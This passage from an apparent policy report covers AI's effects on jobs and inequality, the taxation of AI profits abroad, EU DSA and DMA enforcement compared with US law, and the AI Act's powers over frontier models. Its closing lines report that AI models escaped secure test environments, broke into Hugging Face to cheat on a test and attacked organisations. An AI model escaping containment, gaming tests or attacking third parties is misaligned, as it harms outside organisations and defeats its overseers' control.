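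The difference was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects of more than about 2 per cent after two years. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but very little of this saving led to higher pay.

These records are more reliable than CVs, but they end in 2024, and AI models have become far more capable since then. A study of people who already have jobs may also miss young people whom nobody hired. Bagnoli and colleagues cite a Finnish study that also found very small effects in the first two years, and a British study in which firms more exposed to AI cut junior positions, mostly by hiring less.

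American pay has not fallen in industries exposed to AI. Kandasamy cites an estimate that average weekly wages there rose by 16.7 per cent from autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 per cent in the whole economy. Some of that increase may come from a change in who is employed. If a firm stops hiring juniors on $50,000 and keeps its seniors on $100,000, its average wage rises without anyone getting a raise.

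### Whether AI narrows wage gaps

Earlier waves of computer technology mostly helped educated workers. AI could have the opposite effect, because it can do some of the work that earns them higher pay. In one study, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service agents by 15 per cent on average, and the least experienced agents gained most.

A model by the economists Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle extends this idea to the whole economy. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* reports that, in the model, language models raise average real income by 8.7 per cent, and by about 9.3 per cent for people who did not finish high school. AI makes office work cheaper, so customers buy more of it, but firms need fewer people to do the same amount. Some of the people no longer needed move into other jobs. The share of workers employed as scientific technicians falls by about 2.5 per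 cent, while the share in mechanical and transport jobs rises by almost 1.5 per cent. Mechanics benefit from the cheaper services without facing much competition from AI.

The result depends on how easily people can change jobs. If a laid-off accountant can't retrain, wages in accounting fall further and the pay gaps between occupations grow. Retraining and income support could therefore affect wage inequality as well as help the people who receive them. Carpena and Galle had to estimate the productivity gains in most occupations from an experiment with management consultants, so the direction of their result is more useful than its exact size.

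For now, data on actual use suggest the opposite. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used samples of a million conversations each with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They matched each conversation to an occupation and estimated how many hours it saved. They value the time saved by AI at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP in the 86 countries they cover. Other assumptions about Claude's market share give estimates from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

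Fan and Nguyen also calculated an index that is zero if AI use is proportional to employment across occupations, and positive if well-paid occupations use it more. It was 0.49 in the United States, and rich countries averaged between 0.4 and 0.5. The tilt towards well-paid occupations is weakening in many countries as teachers, office staff and salespeople take up AI. But workers who use AI heavily do not necessarily gain from it. A firm's analysts can count as heavy users until the firm uses AI to replace half of them. Fan and Nguyen do not measure displacement, or whether the value of the saved time goes to workers or their employers.

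Even if wages become more equal, incomes may not. In a 2025 IMF working paper, Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli modelled AI in an economy based on the United Kingdom. In their model, AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing well-paid workers, but wealth inequality increases because those workers own more shares and other assets and gain when returns to capital rise. Income was moving towards owners well before generative AI. According to Kandasamy, labour's share of income in American business fell from 63.3 per cent in 2000 to 59.1 per cent in 2022.

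### Losing a job in four countries

In Ohio, as in every state except Montana, an employer can dismiss a customer service agent without a reason. A large company generally has to give her 60 days' notice if she is part of a mass layoff. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks.

Danish employers can also dismiss staff fairly easily, though office workers get one to six months' notice, depending on how long they have worked there. The main difference is the support workers can get afterwards. A Danish worker who has joined an unemployment insurance fund can receive benefits for up to two years, and the state spends heavily on retraining and job placement. The Danes call this combination "flexicurity".

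Sweden and Germany do more to protect the job itself. A Swedish employer who has too little work must usually dismiss the most recently hired employees first. A German employer with more than ten staff must justify the redundancy and consider age, length of service, disability and family obligations when choosing whom to dismiss. These rules favour older employees over younger ones, which fits the European pattern that Bagnoli and colleagues found.

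The table compares these institutions. Kandasamy compiled the American, Danish and Swedish figures for bargaining, benefits and job programmes, and the Gini coefficients come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| | United States | Denmark | Sweden | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a collective agreement | 9% | 82% | 88% | About half |
| Dismissal when a job disappears | No reason needed in 49 states | Fairly easy, with notice | Usually last hired, first dismissed | Employer must justify it and choose by social criteria |
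| Unemployment benefit, relative to earlier pay | 38% | 64% | 61% | 60% of net pay, or 67% with children |
| Public spending on retraining and job placement | 0.10% of GDP | 2.05% of GDP | 1.27% of GDP | Roughly 0.6% of GDP |
| Gini before taxes and benefits | 0.517 (2021) | 0.445 (2019) | 0.433 (2020) | 0.505 (2022) |
| Gini after taxes and benefits | 0.375 (2021) | 0.268 (2019) | 0.276 (2020) | 0.309 (2022) |

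The benefit rates are not strictly comparable, because countries cap benefits at different levels and the German figure is the legal rate. But as a share of GDP, Denmark spends about 20 times as much as the United States on retraining and job placement, and differences in definitions could not explain a gap that large.

### Incomes before and after taxes

Before taxes and benefits, incomes in Germany are almost as unequal as in the United States. Most of the difference in inequality between the two countries comes from taxes and benefits. In Denmark and Sweden, incomes are more equal to begin with, and taxes and benefits reduce inequality further. Collective bargaining is probably part of the reason for the more equal starting point, because unions there negotiate pay for most of the workforce and tend to raise the lowest wages.

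Part of Germany's measured redistribution comes from how pensions are counted. A retired German who lives on a public pension has almost no income before taxes and benefits, so she looks very poor by that measure and comfortable once benefits are included. For an American with a private pension, much of the same income is counted both before and after taxes and benefits. Even so, a large gap between the two countries remains after taxes and benefits.

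The American figure for 2021 is also unusually low, because Congress was still sending out pandemic payments. The Gini rose from 0.375 that year to 0.396 in 2022, and was provisionally 0.394 in 2023, according to *Gini coefficients of income inequality* (2026), a table of OECD data from the Japanese research institute JILPT. Congress can therefore increase redistribution quickly, but this increase did not last. Nordic Statistics, using a slightly different method, gives 2024 figures of 0.29 for Denmark and the EU and 0.28 for Sweden.

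The American trend has been clearer at the top, where the richest tenth's share of income before tax rose from 34 per cent in 1980 to 47 per cent in 2023, according to the World Inequality Database's *Inequality in 2024*. Generative AI can't have caused much of that rise, so a further increase over the next few years would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

### How far taxes can offset a shift to profits

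A small model shows what would happen if AI moved a large amount of income from wages to profits. L is the labour share. The government taxes all income at the rate t and divides the revenue equally among the population, so the poorer half of the population receives half of it. That half also earns 25 per cent of all wages and 5 per cent of all income from capital. Its share of total income is then

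(1 − t) × (0.25L + 0.05(1 − L)) + 0.5t

Suppose L falls from 0.6 to 0.4. This is nearly five times the fall in the American labour share between 2000 and 2022.

| Tax rate | Poorer half's share when L = 0.6 | Poorer half's share when L = 0.4 | Growth in output needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.6% | 20.4% | About 16% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 27.8% | About 9% |

The higher tax rate reduces the fall only a little, from 3.2 percentage points to 2.4. It mainly gives the poorer half a higher share both before and after the fall. A government could undo the whole fall by raising the tax rate from 20 to about 29 per cent, or from 40 to about 46 per cent. The last column shows that the poorer half can get richer even as its share shrinks, if AI makes the economy grow enough.

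This assumes that the profits stay where the government can tax them. Now let a fraction x of output leave the high-tax country as untaxed profit, for instance as payments to a foreign AI company. For every €100 that leaves, the government loses €40 in tax, of which the poorer half would have received €20. The poorer half also loses €3 of its own income from capital, after tax. Its income, as a share of the country's output, is now

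0.278 − 0.23x

This drops to 0.204, the poorer half's share in the low-tax country, when x is about 0.32. At that point, more than half of all profits go abroad untaxed. In Wossnig's cautious case, AI rent is an eighth of output, and losing all of it would leave the poorer half with about 25 per cent. In his extreme case, the rent is nearly half of output, and losing it all would eliminate the high-tax country's advantage.

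The low-tax country may also receive the profit. If the two economies are the same size and that country taxes the incoming profit at its usual 20 per cent, its poorer half gains as the other country's poorer half loses, and the two groups are equally well off when x is only 0.2.

The model assumes that governments divide their revenue equally, but in practice much of it goes to pensioners, schools and hospitals. It also ignores that taxes may discourage work and investment, and that the poorer half's shares of wages and capital income could change. Using a single tax rate makes Europe's results look better than they should, because most countries tax wages more heavily than profits. If the high-tax country took 50 per cent of wages and 25 per cent of profits, its poorer half's share would fall from 29 per cent to less than 25 per cent as L dropped, a larger fall than in the low-tax country,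 even if no profit went abroad.

### Taxing profits that go abroad

When a French retailer pays an American company for AI, the payment reduces the retailer's taxable profit in France. The American company can often report its profit outside France, because a country normally taxes a foreign company's profit only if the company has a taxable presence there, such as an office or factory. The payment usually raises no net value added tax either, because the retailer can reclaim it.

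Several European governments have responded with digital services taxes, which apply to revenue from local users rather than to profit. France, Italy and Spain charge 3 per cent, and the United Kingdom charges 2 per cent. If a company has French revenue of €1 billion and a profit of €300 million on it, a 3 per cent tax takes €30 million, or a tenth of the profit. If the profit is only €50 million, the same tax takes 60 per cent of it, and a company that loses money still has to pay. This is a serious drawback for AI, because developers have often spent more than they earned.

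The existing taxes also cover mainly online advertising, marketplaces and social media. They generally don't apply when a business pays for access to an AI model. To collect much of the income from AI, governments would have to extend them to these payments, which would resemble the levy on AI revenue that worked in Wossnig's simulations. The United States would probably retaliate. President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes, and Canada dropped its own in June 2025 after he broke off trade talks over it.

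The global minimum tax deals with a different problem, companies reporting their profits in tax havens. It is meant to make multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15 per cent in every country where they report a profit. If a company pays 5 per cent on a profit of €100 million, it owes a further €10 million. The country where it reports the profit can collect this first. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can, and after that the other countries where the company operates.

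In January 2026, more than 140 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the second and third steps, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Ireland can still collect the full 15 per cent on profit that an American AI company reports there. But if the company reports its profit in the United States and deductions reduce its tax there to 10 per cent, Germany and France can no longer claim the difference.

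In the model, the high-tax country loses its advantage at 32 per cent of output. A 15 per cent tax on the profit that leaves would raise that point to about 48 per cent, but only if the customers' country received the money. Even without the American exemption, most of the minimum tax would go elsewhere, because the first claim belongs to the country where the company reports its profit. A separate international plan to let customers' countries tax part of the largest companies' profits has stalled, and the Trump administration has rejected it.

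### Whether welfare states will protect Europe

Europe's welfare states were built to give people who lose their jobs an income until they find new ones, and they should be able to do this if AI displaces some workers. Denmark and Sweden are well prepared for this, but the United States is not. It is less certain that European welfare states would protect people if income shifted permanently from wages to profits, because much of the profit from AI may go abroad.

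Inequality also varies widely within Europe. Bulgaria's Gini after taxes and benefits was 0.37 in 2023, much closer to the American figure than to Slovakia's 0.22. Redistribution has generally declined in rich countries since the mid-1990s, according to the OECD, but it still reduces inequality considerably. The OECD's *Poverty and inequality* reports that taxes and benefits reduced the average Gini from 0.46 to 0.32 in 2021, and that the average after taxes and benefits was the same as in 2012.

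A generous welfare state is evidently compatible with both fast adoption of AI and sound public finances. The Nordic countries have the strongest of these welfare states and are among the leading users of AI in Europe, so they do not fit the opposite claim, that slow adoption will leave these welfare states without money. Danish public spending was 46.5 per cent of GDP in 2024, and the government still had a surplus of 4.5 per cent, according to the OECD.

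The claim is more plausible for France and Italy, where adoption is lower and public debt is high. The effect so far is probably small. Bick and colleagues' estimates of time saved imply that AI has raised American productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more than European productivity. If output were 1 per cent lower as a result, a government that took 45 per cent of output in taxes would lose revenue worth about 0.45 per cent of GDP. France's deficit in 2024 was close to 6 per cent of GDP. Some government costs would also be lower, because the pay of teachers and nurses tends to follow wages in the rest of the economy.

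A lasting gap, like the divergence in productivity since 1995, would be much more serious. In the model, with L at 0.4 and no profit leaving, the low-tax economy would have to be about 36 per cent larger before its poorer half was better off than the high-tax economy's. The United States already produces roughly a third more per person than the EU, so a wider gap could leave Europe's poorer half worse off than America's.

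### The small part played by AI regulation

Little of this depends on AI law, since the AI Act does not set taxes, benefits or minimum wages. Companies may have held back on AI because they expected the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the comparisons within Europe do not suggest a large effect. The mix of workers and firms explains the whole gap in AI use between Sweden, which is under the Act, and the United States. The United Kingdom, which is outside the Act, uses less AI than its mix would predict.

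Regulation could still be behind some of the gap that Bick and colleagues link to employers. A manager who worries about breaking the GDPR may not encourage staff to use a chatbot, and the survey would record this as a lack of encouragement. Some effect is plausible, since Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR reduced firms' computing. But the GDPR can hardly explain the difference between Sweden and Italy, because both countries apply it.

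Fan and Nguyen studied 86 countries and found that those with better "regulatory readiness" for AI gained more from it relative to their GDP. Regulatory readiness measures how well a country's legal framework is prepared for AI, not how strict its rules are, and countries with good legal systems tend to have other advantages too. The finding is therefore weak evidence that regulation helps, but it does not support the idea that countries must avoid AI rules to benefit from AI.

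## Online platforms, speech and market power

Who owns AI affects speech as well as income. Algorithms choose most of what people see on social media, and a few companies own the platforms that run them. The EU regulates these companies through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers how the most powerful platforms treat customers and competitors. The United States relies mostly on antitrust lawsuits, and US law strongly protects platforms' decisions about content.

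### What the DSA requires of the largest platforms

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year, the companies that run them must assess whether their design and algorithms could spread illegal content or harm children, elections or fundamental rights. They must reduce the risks they find and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. They must also give approved researchers access to data, keep a public archive of their advertisements and offer a feed that does not use profiling. No platform may profile children to target ads at them, or use sensitive data such as religion to profile anyone for ads.

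The EU's Digital Services Act leaves it to other laws, many of them national, to define illegal content. If someone reports a post that breaks German law, the platform can become liable for leaving it up. If it removes the post, it has to tell the author why and allow an appeal. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms' systems but does not rule on individual posts.

In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own site. A very high percentage of the chargers that testers bought there for the Commission failed basic safety tests.

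The investigation of Temu began in October 2024, and the company had until August 2026 to propose changes. Regulators then had up to two months to review them. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, but a company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments.

### What the DSA cases have changed

Elon Musk's X received the first DSA fine, €120 million, in December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's paid blue check mark deceived users and that its advertising archive was unreliable. X had also obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

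In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the archive and give researchers free access. The national regulators' joint board had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of how X would audit the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027, about three years after the investigation began, to make the changes. X is also challenging the fine in court, with support from the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

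Like the AI Act, the DSA relies on companies to judge their own risks, and X missed a serious one. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. None of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and X had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 but had not resolved it by early December.

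Settlements have produced quicker changes. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened a case. In November 2026 Meta avoided a fine by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The cases that threaten the companies' business models are unfinished. The Commission has preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram break the DSA (Sarah K, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, 2026, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group). On 3 December it added a preliminary finding about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including some in which AI-generated public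 figures recommend fake investments (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The companies can still contest all of these findings.

The DSA has also begun to cover chatbots. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI must meet the strictest duties by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. It is less clear how far the duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web.

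### How the DMA constrains dominant firms

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", whereas a competition authority normally has to prove that a dominant company's conduct harms competition. A company usually qualifies as a gatekeeper if one of its platforms has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above similar ones from competitors. It must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and it needs users' consent to combine their data across its services. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

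The European Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, against Apple and Meta (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). It fined Google in July 2026 but credited the company with progress on both its search results and its app store (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*).

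| Company and law | Date | What the Commission found | Fine | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DMA | April 2025 | Stopped app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers | €500 million | Allowed more links to outside offers, with new fees |
| Meta, DMA | April 2025 | Made users pay or accept full use of their data for ads | €200 million | Option to share less data, from January 2026 |
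| X, DSA | December 2025 | Deceptive check mark, poor ad archive, obstruction of researchers | €120 million | Better archive and researcher access, due by January 2027 |
| Temu, DSA | May 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment | €200 million | Had to propose changes by August 2026 |
| Google Search, DMA | July 2026 | Favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results | €460 million | New layouts in testing |
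| Google Play, DMA | July 2026 | Restricted developers' outside offers and charged too much for them | €430 million | New terms for developers |

These companies can easily afford the fines. The Google Search fine equals 0.13 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The orders that come with the fines matter more because they can change how a product works.

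Some of the newest orders concern AI. The European Commission requires Google to let Android users start a competing AI assistant by voice and have it act inside apps, for example to book a taxi (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Users will get this from July 2027. From January 2027, Google must also sell anonymised search data to competitors, including chatbots that search the web. Google and the Commission are still discussing how the ban on Google favouring its own services applies to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results.

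The Commission has also used interim measures to protect competing AI assistants. After Meta banned them from WhatsApp and then charged them fees, the Commission ordered it to restore their earlier access for up to three years while the investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. In June 2026, however, the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission, finding that Facebook Marketplace should not fall under the DMA, as The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026) reports.

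### American law on speech and monopoly

Suppose someone falsely accuses a neighbour of theft on Facebook. In the United States, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook, even after telling the company that the post is false. In the EU, Facebook could become liable once it knew about the post. The US rule comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and over good-faith decisions to remove it. Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal charges or copyright claims, and it probably does not cover text that a company's own chatbot generates.

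The First Amendment protects platforms too. Florida and Texas passed laws to stop platforms from removing certain political content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts and explained that choosing and ranking posts can be protected expression, much like editing a newspaper. Congress therefore probably could not follow the EU's Digital Services Act in requiring platforms to reduce the risks of lawful speech.

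The Take It Down Act of 2025, a narrow US law, gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, after the person shown complains. More than 40 state attorneys general have sued Meta since 2023 over features they say addict children. They argue that Section 230 does not apply because the cases concern the product's design rather than users' posts.

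The most important American antitrust case so far is about Google Search. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google spent more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying to be the default, but he banned exclusive contracts, including for its AI app Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

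The two systems therefore reached similar remedies. The American order came almost five years after the government sued. The EU has required Google to share search data since March 2024, but Google will not start doing so on the Commission's terms until January 2027.

American courts can also act faster than the Commission. In April 2025, the month the EU fined Apple, a judge in California barred the company from charging commission when customers follow a link from an American app and pay elsewhere. Apple changed its American rules within days. An appeals court later decided that Apple could charge some commission, but developers kept the right to use the links. But a government that relies on lawsuits can lose them. In November 2025 a judge rejected the federal case against Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, mainly because of competition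 from TikTok.

### What users have gained or lost

There is no good estimate of how much the DSA has reduced illegal content or harm to children. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public database, but the data are poor. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million reports that eight social networks filed in the database's first 100 days. They found large differences between the platforms and many inconsistencies, especially in X's reports.

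Germany's earlier law, which from 2018 threatened large platforms with fines for failing to remove illegal posts, provides better evidence. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts then became less hateful, and that anti-refugee crimes fell by about 1 per cent for every standard deviation of far-right social media use in an area. The effect is small, but it suggests that moderation can reduce violence.

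Such laws could also lead platforms to remove lawful posts. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, studied comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent were legal, depending on the country and platform. But platforms' own rules ban much lawful material everywhere, and page owners delete comments too. Without a comparison group outside Europe, the study cannot show that European law caused the removals.

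The DMA has had a visible effect on browser choice. DW reports that the Commission closed one case against Apple after the company made it easier to pick a default browser and delete Safari. Mozilla says daily Firefox users on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after Apple introduced a choice screen in 2024. But Firefox started from a very small share, so most iPhone users still use Safari.

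Google had roughly nine tenths of European searches before the DMA applied, and still did in 2025, according to StatCounter. An American field experiment by Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues (2025) helps explain why its share barely changed. Making Google users choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. Among those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep using it. People seem to need experience of an alternative more than a list of options. The new rules for AI assistants, which have not yet started, might have a larger effect because fewer people have settled habits there.

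The evidence on prices is weaker. An Apple-funded study found that when Apple's fees in Europe fell, developers left more than 90% of prices unchanged or raised them. The study covered only a few months, and Apple had an interest in the result. Rao (2026) reports in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* that Google says showing fewer of its own travel results significantly reduced bookings. That could hurt hotels that sell directly to travellers, even if comparison sites gained.

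### Whether Europe is building tools of control

The most serious concern about the European model is what a later government could do with its powers. The Commission is a political body as well as a regulator, and a platform that fears a large fine has a reason to remove posts the Commission dislikes. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, sent Musk a letter reminding him of X's duties under the DSA just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. The Commission said it had not approved the letter, and Breton resigned a month later. Defenders can point out that none of the fines so far has punished a political opinion, and that platforms can challenge every decision in court.

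The Commission's 2022 proposal to scan private messages is harder to defend. It would let authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material. End-to-end encryption prevents the service from reading messages, so software on the phone would have to check each picture before it was sent. A government could make the same software look for other pictures by changing the list of what it searches for. The software could also make errors. If Europeans sent a billion pictures a day and it wrongly flagged one in a million, up to 1,000 innocent people a day would come under suspicion.

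Supporters reply that scanning catches criminals. In 2024 the German federal police received 205,728 tips about child abuse material, most of which began with companies scanning their own services. About half had no criminal relevance, but more than 100,000 did. Wider encryption would cut off many such tips. Nevertheless, by November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states had taken positions against compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. The episode suggests that EU institutions can stop an intrusive proposal, although it took them more than three years.

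The United Kingdom has gone further. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, and since July 2025 it has required reliable age checks for pornography and for material that encourages suicide or self-harm. BBC Verify found that X and Reddit had also restricted posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine for people who had not proved their age. Daily users of virtual private networks, which can hide a person's location, rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million, then fell to around 900,000, according to the regulator Ofcom. The Act also lets Ofcom order services to scan private messages, but the government has said Ofcom would do so only once suitable technology exists.

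Age checks also create records that criminals can steal. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. The EU is developing an app that would tell a website that a person is old enough without identifying them. This would remove much of the privacy risk, but adults would still have to prove their age to read some lawful material. Defenders of age checks compare them with showing identification in a shop, and point out that asking children to state their own age has not worked.

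EU rules may become stricter. In a non-binding vote in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 on social media, with parents able to give permission from 13. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover addictive design.

Age checks exist in the United States as well as Europe. About half of American states require them for pornography, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang and colleagues, found that these state laws reduced searches for the largest compliant site by 51 per cent. Searches for a large site that ignored the laws rose by 48 per cent, so many people, possibly including children, switched sites.

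### The power of a few owners

Without laws like the DSA, a platform's owner decides almost alone what its algorithm promotes. Nelson warned in 2025 that Musk controlled a major AI platform and social network while directing American technology policy. Musk has since left the government, but he still owns X and Grok. Voters cannot remove him, and users have no say in how X ranks their posts.

An experiment on X suggests that this power can change political views. Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some questions, such as the criminal investigations of Trump, but did not change which party they supported. Moving to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, probably because people kept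 following the accounts that the algorithm had shown them. The DSA gives Europeans the right to a feed without profiling, but this result suggests that switching to it later may not undo the algorithm's influence.

By contrast, an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues found no significant change in users' political attitudes. They gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, and those users spent less time on the platforms. The effect of a feed's algorithm on political attitudes may depend on the platform and on what its owner chooses to promote. Neither experiment proves that an owner set out to influence politics.

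Outsiders find it hard to tell when a platform's owner has changed its algorithm to favour certain posts. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) calculated that views of Elon Musk's posts on X rose by 138 per cent after mid-July 2024, when he endorsed Trump. They suspected a change in the algorithm, but someone tried to assassinate Trump the same day, so public interest might explain part of the increase. Researchers could probably have settled the question with access to X's internal data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to such data when they study risks to the EU, but American researchers have no equivalent right.

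Defenders of the American approach answer that people can leave. Millions moved from X to the smaller Bluesky after the 2024 election, and TikTok became large enough to weaken the government's case against Meta. But someone who leaves X loses the audience they built there, and politicians and journalists have reasons to stay as long as the others do. The DMA makes it easier to leave WhatsApp by requiring it to let people exchange messages with users of other services, but it has no such rule for social networks.

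They also argue that a government with enough power to correct Musk could use it to help him instead. American experience supports this worry, but it also shows that a government can influence platforms without a law like the DSA. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business, and in January 2026 control went to a group that includes Oracle, whose founder is an ally of Trump. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the US attorney general demanded it. The First Amendment limits such pressure, but Apple chose not to fight it. Because a few companies control what most people can install or read, an official may need to persuade only one of them.

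## Control over the most capable models

Only a few companies can build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the leading companies are nearly all American. These models can already find security flaws that human experts have missed. A company or government whose model was far better than everyone else's could break into other people's computers or watch a whole population with a small staff, and the people affected might never find out.

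A small staff also means fewer officials who might talk to a journalist or refuse to take part. The public would lose control faster this way than through the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

Private ownership of the models is a weak safeguard because a government can pressure the owner. According to Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted its models would not be used for legal mass surveillance. If the surveillance was legal, Anthropic's refusal was one of the few obstacles to it, and voters have no say in what the company refuses.

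### The EU's duties and powers

The AI Act covers every general-purpose AI model sold in the EU, wherever its developer is based. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission says developers must notify it of these models, evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The risks include help with biological weapons and loss of human control, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

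Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

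Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Refusing to answer a request can itself lead to a fine, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the limit on fines in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026):

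maximum fine = €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with sales of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases. The Commission is much milder in its own guidance, where it calls informal talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if talks are not sufficient. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules.

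### The AI Office's staff

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI says about 35 people work on enforcement. These counts are close, though they may cover slightly different groups. If ten developers had models with systemic risk, the safety team would have fewer than four people for each.

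The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

A small staff matters because much of the system depends on what developers report about themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these reports, including how much computing power a developer used and how a model performed in tests. An official who can only read a company's test results is unlikely to notice a test the company left out.

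### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Days before the new powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

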